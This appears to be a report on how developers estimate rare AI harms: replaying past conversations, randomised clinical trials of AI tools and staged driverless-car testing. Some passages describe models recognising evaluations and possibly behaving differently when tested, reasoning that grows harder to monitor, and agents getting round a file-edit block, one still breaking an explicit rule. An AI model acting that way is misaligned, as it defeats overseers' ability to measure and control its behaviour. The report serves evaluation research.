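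Chance variation in sampling cannot explain an error this large. If the team replayed about 200,000 conversations, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 means about three cases, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4.4 per 100,000.

To find the cause of such errors, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and users were the same, any difference from the real rate must come mainly from the simulation. They compared this replay with GPT-5.4's replies to GPT-5.2's conversations to measure the effect of changes in the preceding conversation. The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main fault was that it generated replies with different software from the live service, and it has since corrected this.

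This result is encouraging, because engineers can repair a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will do. But it shows only that traffic changed little between two similar models a few months apart. The rate of a typical misbehaviour also varied more during one model's period of use than between one model and the next, though changes to the model's standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying only the most recent conversations.

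Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal new problems. The team's auditor found the behaviour in simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have caught it before release. But the team already knew about the problem, and it was fairly common, so this one success doesn't show how often the auditor would miss something rarer or better hidden.

### Whether the model knows it is being tested

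According to OpenAI, models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which test whether a model acts as its developers intend. Replay should reduce this problem because the conversations are real. Williams and colleagues checked this in three ways using GPT-5.2. They gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", which means reasoning about how others oversee or grade it.

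| Measure | Real conversations | Replayed conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector labels the transcript a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector relied mainly on obvious features, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved schoolwork or users casually trying out the model. According to a reply in a forum discussion of Williams and colleagues' work, the model may have mentioned tests less often in replay than in real use because tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that has changed since the model last read it, can make a model suspicious.

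These figures greatly affect what a clean result is worth. Suppose a model causes harm once in 10,000 conversations when it believes the user is real, and never when it recognises a test. A developer runs 300,000 test conversations, and the model recognises 99% of them. Only 3,000 could then reveal the harm, and there is a 74% chance that none will. The rule of three would give an upper bound of one in 100,000, ten times lower than the true rate. If a share a of the conversations is recognisable, the correct bound is:

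upper bound = 3/[n × (1 − a)]

If the model can identify 99% of the test conversations as tests (a = 99%), the bound is one in 1,000. If it can identify only 5%, as in replay, 285,000 conversations could reveal the harm, and about 28 of them would. The calculation assumes the worst case, in which the model never shows the harm in a conversation it can identify as a test. In practice, a model that can identify a test when asked may not consider the question otherwise, or may behave the same anyway.

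An important limit of the comparison is that GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. Before a real release, a new model takes over from an older one and might notice the difference. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the earlier model matters. Six models judged whether transcripts of real use came from tests, and about 11% of the variation in their answers depended on which model had written the transcript. After each judge rewrote the end of the conversations, up to the last nine messages, the original model still accounted for 8% to 11% of the variation.

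The older model's style can make a conversation look more or less like a test, so this doesn't mean models can recognize replayed conversations as tests. All six judges found transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use. Li and colleagues recommend replaying conversations from the same model family, as OpenAI did. They also found that the newest model in each of three companies' model families was best at telling tests from real use, so developers need to repeat the check for every release.

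Awareness is also harder to measure in more recent models. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment tests in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for an earlier version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware, or it may only have put less of its reasoning into words. Transformer reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra mentioned tests much more often than Sol, and that Apollo therefore doubted the value of its own results. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says that the model's reasoning has become harder to monitor. This affects replay because graders read the reasoning to detect some kinds of dishonesty.

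### Replaying the work of agents

Replay is harder when the model acts as an agent, because its next step depends on files, websites and programs that have changed since the original conversation. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems would also risk causing the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore uses another language model to simulate the result of each action.

Williams and colleagues tried this with about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI employees. They gave the simulating model the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. They then gave a detector a real ending and a simulated one to identify which was real. The detector chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when the simulator had all of them. Random guessing would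 give 50%.

However, the detector and the simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they may have shared blind spots. A better check was to replay GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself. The simulated rates of misbehaviour were just about within the margin of error of the real ones. This supports the simulation but does not test a forecast for a new model.

OpenAI has continued to use replay. The GPT-5.5 system card describes estimating rates of forbidden content from recent GPT-5.4 conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, the company simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and Astra raised about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*. A failure that never appeared in 54,000 independent tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000 tasks.

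Replaying past conversations also leaves a gap for very long tasks. After a long-running model failed in new ways during internal use, OpenAI paused access, built tests from those failures and added monitoring of whole tasks before restoring limited access.

### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors cannot see OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to let researchers publish. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these chats with each of three models. The predicted failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when the predictions came from recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat were right 64% of the time about which of two models would misbehave less. Outside auditors would also have to grade responses without seeing the models' reasoning.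 When graders worked this way, the average error for dishonest behaviour was 3.1 instead of 2.5, a difference that could be due to chance.

These are good results for conversations that old, but they do not extend to agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found much larger errors for six kinds of misbehaviour connected with agents' work. The errors were about 37 times as large on a raw average, which a few extreme misses can dominate. About two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

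Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models in both rankings, their order almost matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents scenarios to provoke serious misconduct. A model's behaviour in ordinary conversations may indicate something about its tendency towards serious misconduct, or Petri's overall scores may depend mostly on ordinary faults, such as invented facts. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. An OpenAI model judged the replies and may have favoured its own company's models. A second judge produced nearly the same order, but it was also an OpenAI model.

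Outsiders cannot fully replicate OpenAI's forecasts because doing so requires its private data. The closest independent work tests a related idea in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026). Lim and Neo started from 100 public coding sessions and had another model play the user and the tools, steering each session towards a situation where the tested model could overstep. A judge compared the resulting sessions with other real ones and rated them the more realistic 42% of the time, compared with 43% for the original sessions and 29% for scenarios invented from scratch. In 900 audits, no model stated that it was being tested, and five showed some suspicion.

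One scenario blocked the model from changing a file. All three models got around the block in 87% to 94% of sessions. When an explicit rule prohibited this, two of them stopped completely, but Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13 of 100 sessions. Lim and Neo's method is good at finding such differences, but because it steers the sessions, it does not estimate how often they would matter in ordinary use. All the sessions also began with a Claude model, and Lim and Neo did not measure whether the three models, none of which was a Claude model, noticed this.

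### The rarest failures

OpenAI says its experiments could not be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages contains one case on average and has a 37% chance of containing none, so an estimate near this limit is very rough.

Discovering a new kind of failure requires more cases. Williams and colleagues assumed that their auditor would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times. They allowed a 5% chance of missing at least one of up to ten new behaviours, so each could have at most a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. This requires an average of 20 cases in a sample of about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4, or about one in 35,000. The auditor found no new behaviour, but this is evidence only about behaviours at least that common, and only if the assumption about the auditor is right.

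A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays. Raising the chance to 95% would take about 30 million replays. OpenAI has more than enough conversations for that, but it would have to generate and grade 30 million replies. Even very accurate graders would probably produce far more false reports than the three or so real failures expected.

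Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which divides conversations into groups and replays more of the riskier ones. Like importance sampling, it then corrects for the imbalance:

estimated rate = Σ Wₕ × kₕ/nₕ, summing over all groups h

Wₕ is the group's share of all conversations, nₕ is the number replayed and kₕ is the number of harmful replies. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 lets the model delete files, and one in 10,000 of those ends in a harmful deletion. The overall rate of harmful deletions is then one in ten million, but 30,000 replays from this group would have a 95% chance of including at least one. A classifier that needs little compute could pick out the group. OpenAI has announced a tool of this kind, LASER, which combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the conversations most worth evaluating.

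Stratified sampling makes it much easier to find a harm in a group that the developer already suspects, but it is less useful for showing that the whole system is safe. If the developer also replays 100,000 of the other conversations and finds nothing, the upper bound on the failure rate in those conversations is still three in 100,000, which is 300 times the rate of the harmful deletions. To claim a tighter upper bound for the whole system, the developer would need some other reason to believe that the remaining conversations are safe.

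Past conversations, like other evidence from earlier versions of a model, reveal little about harms that depend on an ability those versions lacked, however the developer chooses the sample.

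## Comparative trials with people

Replaying a conversation can show what a new model would write, but not what would happen to the person who read it. To learn that, testers need people who use the system and a comparison group of similar people who don't, because some harm would have happened without it. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues) reports a trial in Kenya in which 14 patients died or were hospitalized after seeing a clinician with an AI assistant, compared with 17 in the group whose clinicians had no assistant.

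Researchers should assign clinicians to groups at random. If clinicians could choose their group, those who volunteered to try the assistant might be more careful than their colleagues, which would make the assistant look safer than it is. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody has measured.

### Patients, clinicians or clinics

The simplest method is to randomise individuals. This works well if what happens to one person doesn't affect anyone else, but colleagues who use the same software share what they learn from it. A nurse who learns from an assistant that two drugs are dangerous together will remember this when treating the next patient, even if that patient is in the comparison group. Statisticians call this contamination. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, advises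 researchers to randomise at the level at which people influence each other.

Cluster randomisation assigns whole groups, such as all the patients of one clinician or all the staff of one clinic. This reduces the effective sample size. The Kenyan trial randomised 103 clinicians, who saw about 91 patients each. If the correlation between the outcomes of patients with the same clinician were only 0.01, the 9,347 patients in the analysis would provide as much information as about 4,900 independent ones.

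In a stepped-wedge trial, every site eventually gets the system, but at a randomly assigned time. For example, eight clinics might start without it, and two might switch it on each month until all have it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial of this kind at four stroke centres. Software that detected blocked arteries on scans and alerted the team shortened the time to treatment by about 11 minutes among 243 patients. The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better.

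The stepped-wedge design suits a developer who plans a gradual release anyway, since each step can also serve as a gate. Its weakness is that the system is always more common late in the trial than early. If a flu season begins or the developer updates the model halfway through, analysts have to separate the effects of that change from those of the system itself.

For software that colleagues share, randomising whole clinics or teams is usually best if there are enough of them, and a stepped wedge is a reasonable choice if there are few. Randomising clinicians within each clinic, as in Kenya, is a compromise. It helps balance the kinds of patient in each group, but colleagues in different groups can talk to each other, and patients can see clinicians from both groups. The Kenyan team had to exclude 306 patients who had done so.

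### Showing that a system is not much worse

No trial can prove that a new system causes exactly as much harm as current practice, so the planners of a non-inferiority trial choose the largest increase in harm they will tolerate, called the non-inferiority margin. The system passes if the results rule out a larger increase. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a very small trial would show none between almost any two systems.

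The sample size comes from the earlier formula for comparing two versions, with the margin Δ in place of the difference to detect. If both groups really have the same harm rate p, the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / Δ²

The value 1.645 replaces 1.96 because the 5% error rate is now one-sided: it is the chance of passing a system that is worse than current practice by exactly the margin. Power is again 80%, here the chance of passing an equally safe system. Suppose a harm affects 2 people in 1,000 and the margin is 0.5 in 1,000:

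n = 6.18 × 2 × 0.002 × 0.998 / 0.0005² ≈ 99,000

The trial therefore needs about 198,000 people in total. Each group would have about 198 harms, and the two counts would typically differ by about 20 by chance. The margin equals about 50 extra harms. The trial can rule out that many only if the group with the system has no more than about 16 more harms than the other group.

| Harm rate without the system | Margin | People needed per group |
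|---|---|---|
| 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.5 in 1,000 | 99,000 |
| 2 in 1,000 | 0.25 in 1,000 | 395,000 |
| 2 in 10,000 | 0.5 in 10,000 | 989,000 |

A trial can be smaller if planners have good reason to think the new system is safer. If its true harm rate were 1.8 in 1,000 instead of 2, about 48,000 people per group would be enough for the 0.5 margin.

Contamination is especially dangerous in a non-inferiority trial because it helps a harmful system pass, whereas in a trial designed to detect a benefit it makes success less likely. Suppose the system raises the harm rate from 2.0 to 2.6 per 1,000, an increase larger than the margin. If a quarter of the comparison group are in effect exposed to the system, the group's rate rises to 2.15 and the difference shrinks to 0.45, which is within the margin.

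### Who sets the margin

Halving the margin quadruples the size of the trial, so whoever pays for it has a reason to want a wide margin. Setting the margin requires a judgement about how much extra harm the system's benefits would justify, which statistics cannot settle. The upper limit in the rotavirus vaccine trial was ten times the normal rate of bowel blockage. A limit that high can be reasonable when a complication is very rare and the disease is common and deadly, but not for a tool whose main benefit is saving staff time.

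The investigators usually propose the margin, and an ethics committee reviews the plan. People who would bear the harm should also have a say, particularly if someone else gets the benefit. The planners should publish the margin before the trial starts, because anyone who has seen the results can choose a margin to fit them.

If developers allow each version's harm rate to be up to 20% higher than the previous version's, three updates in a row could raise the rate by 73% without any of them failing its trial. Developers can prevent this by measuring each margin from the original practice instead of the latest version.

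### Mammography in Sweden

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial was large enough to study an uncommon harm. Some women still develop breast cancer between screenings, and these interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram in the Swedish screening programme. In MASAI, an AI system called Transpara gave each woman's images a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the images that scored 10, and one read the rest, with the AI's score in view. The danger was that a single reader would miss cancers.

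Researchers had already tested the same version of Transpara on past mammograms. In the trial itself, which Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, a computer assigned each woman to a group after the radiographer had taken the images, so neither she nor the radiographer knew her group. The radiologists did know, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Women could opt out, but only 127 of the first 80,160 did, so the participants closely resembled the women who normally come for screening.

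The trial's planners scheduled a safety analysis after 80,000 women. They expected two radiologists without AI to find about 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and they could halt the trial if the rate with AI was 3 or lower. The trial continued after the analysis showed that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. AI also reduced the number of readings by 44%. In both groups, 1.5% of women were called back for further tests but did not have cancer.

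This check was useful but came late, after three quarters of the women had entered the trial. If radiologists had detected 3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 5, they would have missed about 80 cancers in the AI group before the analysis. The team had some earlier protection because it monitored how often radiologists called women back, and a fall in that rate could have revealed missed cancers.

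Finding more cancers did not show that the method was better for patients. The AI group had 60 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 38 in the other group, and some cancers of this kind would never cause illness. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which took at least two more years of follow-up to measure. Lång and colleagues had weighed the risk of missed cancers against the saving in radiologists' work and set the margin at 20% more interval cancers than with standard reading.

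*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final result for 105,934 women, 19 of whom were excluded. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% interval 0.65 to 1.18). The whole interval was below the allowed maximum of 1.2, so AI-supported reading counted as non-inferior. Radiologists found 80.5% of all cancers at screening with AI, compared with 73.8% without.

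The trial passed narrowly. Applying the rates to the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. Two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper limit past 1.2. Lång and colleagues had expected at least 80% power from a total of 100,000 women, but the formula above gives about 175,000 per group if the two methods are equally safe. A trial of this size was likely to succeed only if AI-supported reading was better than reading without AI, which it may well be.

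The result rules out, at 95% confidence, an increase of more than about one interval cancer per 3,200 women screened. This is strong evidence by the standards of AI testing, though it comes from one reading centre, one AI system and mostly experienced radiologists. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused illness.

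### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, has tested a language model called AI Consult in two large studies. AI Consult checks a patient's record while the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. The clinician makes every final decision.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) describes the earlier study, which OpenAI funded and helped to analyse. Penda randomly gave AI Consult to half the clinicians at each of 15 clinics and ran it in silent mode for the others, so the researchers could count the warnings that the comparison group would have seen. In the first month, clinicians who could see the red warnings left almost as many unresolved as clinicians who could not. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool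 and told each clinician how they ranked. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and this campaign, and a clinic that only installs the software should expect a smaller effect.

According to iAfrica, an African news site, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Two patients died whose deaths clinicians might have prevented by following the warnings. Penda's safety reviewers found no case in which the model's advice directly harmed a patient. With 20,589 visits in the AI group, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the rate of such harm at one in 6,900 visits. But Penda had follow-up data for only 38% of those visits. If reviewers could have learned of harm only in those cases, the bound is one in 2,600. Reviewers would also have trouble recognising harm caused when a green signal made a clinician less careful.

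The later trial, by Agweyu and colleagues, had 9,691 patients and ran from April to July 2025. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the comparison group, but after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The result probably reversed because the groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the comparison group, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is more trustworthy, but its 95% interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not show a benefit.

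The table compares what these results rule out at 95% confidence. The last column applies the upper limit of each ratio to the rate in the comparison group.

| Trial and harm | Rate with AI, per 1,000 | Rate without AI, per 1,000 | Extra harm the trial could not exclude, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI: interval cancer | 1.55 | 1.76 | 0.3 |
| Kenya: treatment failure | 21.7 | 20.2 | 1.6 |
| Kenya: death or hospital admission | 3.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |

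The Kenyan trial could not rule out that AI Consult nearly doubled the rate of the most serious outcome. Reviewers examined all 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the study and attributed none to AI Consult. If they judged every case correctly, the upper bound on such harm is about one in 1,600 patients, roughly a fifth of the bound from comparing the groups. The group comparison is less precise, but it doesn't depend on anyone recognising that the software contributed to a death.

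Experts also reviewed 1,000 red warnings and judged 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians ignored 23% of the 1,000 warnings, so bad advice did not always lead to bad care. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that detecting a modest improvement in patients' health in such clinics would take more than 100,000 patients. Detecting a modest deterioration would take a similar number.

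### How people respond to planted mistakes

If a system seldom gives dangerous advice, a trial may end before anyone receives any. Researchers can instead plant mistakes and measure how often people follow them, as in the earlier example of nurses checking drafts. Sánchez describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

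If a real system made such a mistake once in 10,000 mammograms, and experienced readers responded as they did in the experiment, the mistakes would add about one wrong rating per 27,000 mammograms. A trial that relied on these mistakes occurring naturally would need hundreds of thousands of mammograms to measure that increase. The experiment's figures may not apply to hospitals, though, because 12 of its 40 test suggestions were wrong and no patient's health depended on the readings.

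Training may not solve the problem. In another trial that Sánchez reviews, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those given deliberately wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those given unaltered advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

### Guidelines and the record of registered trials

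*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to list the harms they will look for before the trial begins, including overreliance, loss of skill and psychological effects. They should measure harms the same way in both groups and report all of them in the main results, whether or not the differences are statistically significant. They should also check whether more people drop out of one group, since people may leave because of a harm. In the Kenyan trial, the team lost contact with 61 patients in the AI group and 29 in the comparison group. The difference of 32 patients may have nothing to do with harm, but it is four times the difference in treatment failures.

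Its statistical advice is better suited to finding benefits than harms. For new claims about the effects of AI, it recommends a p-value threshold of 0.005 instead of 0.05, with some flexibility for very large preregistered trials. At 80% power, the stricter threshold requires about 70% more people. This sensibly protects against exaggerated claims of benefit, but researchers who applied it to harms would miss more of them.

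The guidelines also suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations when the expected effect is unknown, which requires roughly 170 to 300 people per group. If none of 300 people suffers a particular harm, its rate could still be as high as 1%. A trial that follows this advice can therefore be far too small to study rare harms, so planners need a separate sample-size calculation for the harms they fear most. It is not yet known whether using the guidelines in real trials improves research.

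Most trials are smaller still. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) used language models to identify and classify 8,532 AI-related studies on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US registry that includes studies from around the world. Of these, 30.5% were randomised, and the median study had 193 participants. Some 35% had fewer than 100, which Rokach considers generally too few to estimate safety reliably. If half of 193 participants used the AI and none suffered a given harm, the upper bound on the harm rate would be about 3%.

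Rokach's analysis shows how little most of these studies could have detected. It does not measure how safe the systems were, because Rokach did not count the harms that the studies observed. It also omits studies that hospitals run as internal quality improvement, which often need no registration.

Combining fifty small trials with 100 AI users each would give a total of 5,000 users. If the harm never occurred, the upper bound on its rate would fall to one in 1,700. The trials would have to test similar systems and define and record the harm in the same way. *Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to report their results in a form that others can combine.

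### Models that change during the trial

A common objection to randomised trials of AI is that they take too long. MASAI enrolled its first woman in April 2021 and published its main result in January 2026. By then there was a newer version of Transpara, the AI system it tested. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares the trial's version, 1.7, with version 2.1 on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave that score to about 45% of interval cancers.

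Researchers can freeze the model for the length of the trial, as *Principles and Guidelines* recommends. This makes the result easy to interpret, but the version tested may no longer be on sale. Freezing the model also requires the supplier's cooperation, because a company that hosts a model can update it without telling the researchers.

Lång and colleagues instead stored the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run later versions of the AI on them and compare the scores with what happened to the women. This takes few resources and can catch a version that is worse at spotting cancer. Like silent mode, it cannot show how radiologists would have acted on the new scores.

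Researchers can update an AI system during a trial and still make a fair comparison if both groups run at the same time. However, the result is an average across all the versions used, which can hide a faulty one. If one update tripled the harm rate for one month of a ten-month trial, the overall rate would rise by only 20%. Researchers should therefore record which version each person used and check the results after every update.

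### Harms that outlast the trial

Dependence and loss of skill may take months or years to develop, but the Kenyan trial lasted less than three months and followed each patient for 14 days. Sánchez found only one study that directly measured whether clinicians had lost skill. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Before their centres introduced an AI detection tool, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after the tool was introduced, this fell to 22.4% in the examinations they did without it. The study was not randomised, and a change in the mix of patients could explain some of the fall.

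This harm is common enough that a randomised trial could measure it without being very large. At the end of the trial, both groups would work without AI for a while, and the researchers would compare their performance. By the two-group formula, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations per group, or more after allowing for clustering by doctor. The difficulty is keeping the groups separate for long enough.

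MASAI could not have detected whether working with AI made radiologists worse at reading images without it, because the same radiologists read images for both groups. Such a loss of skill would have led to more interval cancers in the comparison group, making the AI look safer. Lång and colleagues warn that radiologists may come to rely on the system too much over time. Assigning each radiologist to one group for the whole trial would avoid the problem but would reduce the effective sample size.

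Emotional dependence on a chatbot is harder to study because it is rarer. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show signs of unusually strong attachment in a given week. If that is roughly the baseline rate, a trial to detect a new version that doubles it would need about 15,600 people per group who stay on their assigned version until the week when researchers measure the rate. A company with hundreds of millions of users can arrange that by keeping a randomly chosen group on the old version after release. It would have to keep the old version running for months, and if the new one turned out to be safer, that group would have gone without it.

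## Driverless cars as a case of staged road testing

Companies that build driverless cars put them on the road in stages and compare their crash rate with that of human drivers in the same places. They seldom run randomised trials. Harm is easier to count than with a chatbot, because a crash leaves damage and usually a report, and the cars record how many miles they drive. But deaths are so rare per mile that even the largest fleet's record is weak evidence about the death rate.

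Developers start with simulated roads and closed tracks, where the public is not at risk. The cars then use public roads with a safety driver, who takes over when something looks wrong. After a takeover, engineers can work out what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in, much as testers can count the harmful drafts that nurses catch. Next the cars drive with nobody at the wheel, then carry paying passengers, and finally move on to new cities, freeways and higher speeds.

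### California's gates

California requires this order. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the current rules on April 28, 2026, and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The table gives the main conditions for ordinary cars. Heavy trucks must complete ten times as many test miles.

| Stage | Who is newly at risk | Main conditions for entering it |
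|---|---|---|
| Simulation and closed tracks | Company staff at most | None |
| Public roads with a safety driver | Test drivers and other road users | Testing permit |
| Driverless testing | Road users, with no driver to step in | 50,000 miles with a safety driver, and a safety case |
| Paid service | Passengers | 50,000 driverless miles, and a safety case |
| New areas, road types or much higher speeds | People in the new places | 25,000 more test miles, and an updated safety case |

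The mileage conditions can catch only common faults. Human drivers have roughly four police-reported crashes per million miles in the cities where driverless taxis run, or 0.2 per 50,000 miles. A car that crashed ten times as often would still have a 13% chance of covering 50,000 miles without a crash. At the death rate for human driving, the chance of a death over that distance is about one in 1,800.

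Much therefore depends on the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the car is safe enough. Under the rules described by PropertyCasualty360 (2018), a manufacturer certified that it had tested its cars and was satisfied that they were safe. Manufacturers must still certify this, but the DMV now also reviews the safety case and may bring in outside experts. Before allowing paid service, the DMV must find that the cars pose no "unreasonable risk" of accident, death or injury. The law firm Covington (2026) points out that the rules do not define this phrase. Like the frameworks for medical AI, the rules set a minimum exposure or a process but no acceptable harm rate.

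*Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the DMV's rules for commercial use, lists seven changes that require an amended permit. They include new roads, new hours of operation and an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour. New driving software is not on the list, so a company can replace the software the DMV based its decision on without driving another 25,000 test miles.

### The suspension of Cruise

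Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, had passed every stage of approval then required. In August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services separately from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), allowed Cruise to charge for rides across San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed.

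On October 2, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the DMV, Cruise had at first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise replied that it had shown them the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired concluded that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing all of it clearly, and that Cruise's staff had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

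When Cruise recalled its software, it estimated that a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A 50,000-mile test would have had at most a 0.5% chance of revealing the fault. When a harm is this rare, the first case will probably occur after the cars have passed their last required test. The regulator can then respond properly only if the company reports the case in full.

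Under the current rules, the DMV can suspend a permit over misleading information in any submission, including routine data reports. It can also impose lesser restrictions, such as fewer cars, a smaller area, shorter hours or a return to safety drivers. These are a sensible response to a single alarming event that is too serious to ignore but may not be enough evidence for a full suspension. A company might also report a fault more readily if it expected to lose part of its fleet for a month instead of all of it indefinitely.

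### The RAND calculation

Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, estimates how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than that. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

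Showing an improvement takes much longer, because a fleet that is slightly safer than human drivers will still have deaths. If λ₀ is the human rate and λ₁ the fleet's lower rate, the number of miles needed is:

n = λ₁ × [(1.645 + 0.84)/(λ₀ − λ₁)]²

The values 1.645 and 0.84 mean the same as in the non-inferiority trials. Showing that the cars' death rate is 20% below the human one would take 11 billion miles of driving. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same hundred cars.

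| What the fleet has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed. That rate had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, mostly because cars became safer. If it keeps falling, a fleet that takes decades to match today's rate may by then be less safe than human drivers.

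Larger improvements are easier to prove. If a fleet had 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, a test of about 580 million miles would have an 87% chance of showing that it was safer. The fleet would pass if it had no more than two deaths. These figures come from an exact calculation because the formula is unreliable when it predicts only a few deaths.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before release. At the time, Google's fleet, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Waymo has since driven hundreds of millions of miles, but only by carrying passengers. The best evidence about the cars' safety therefore came from driving that already exposed people to them.

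### Waymo's record to June 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It publishes a comparison with human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences. The intervals are approximate and do not include uncertainty in the human benchmark.

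| Crashes involving | Waymo | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| An airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These differences are too large to be due to chance. An earlier peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. The reduction has persisted as the number of miles driven has grown almost fivefold.

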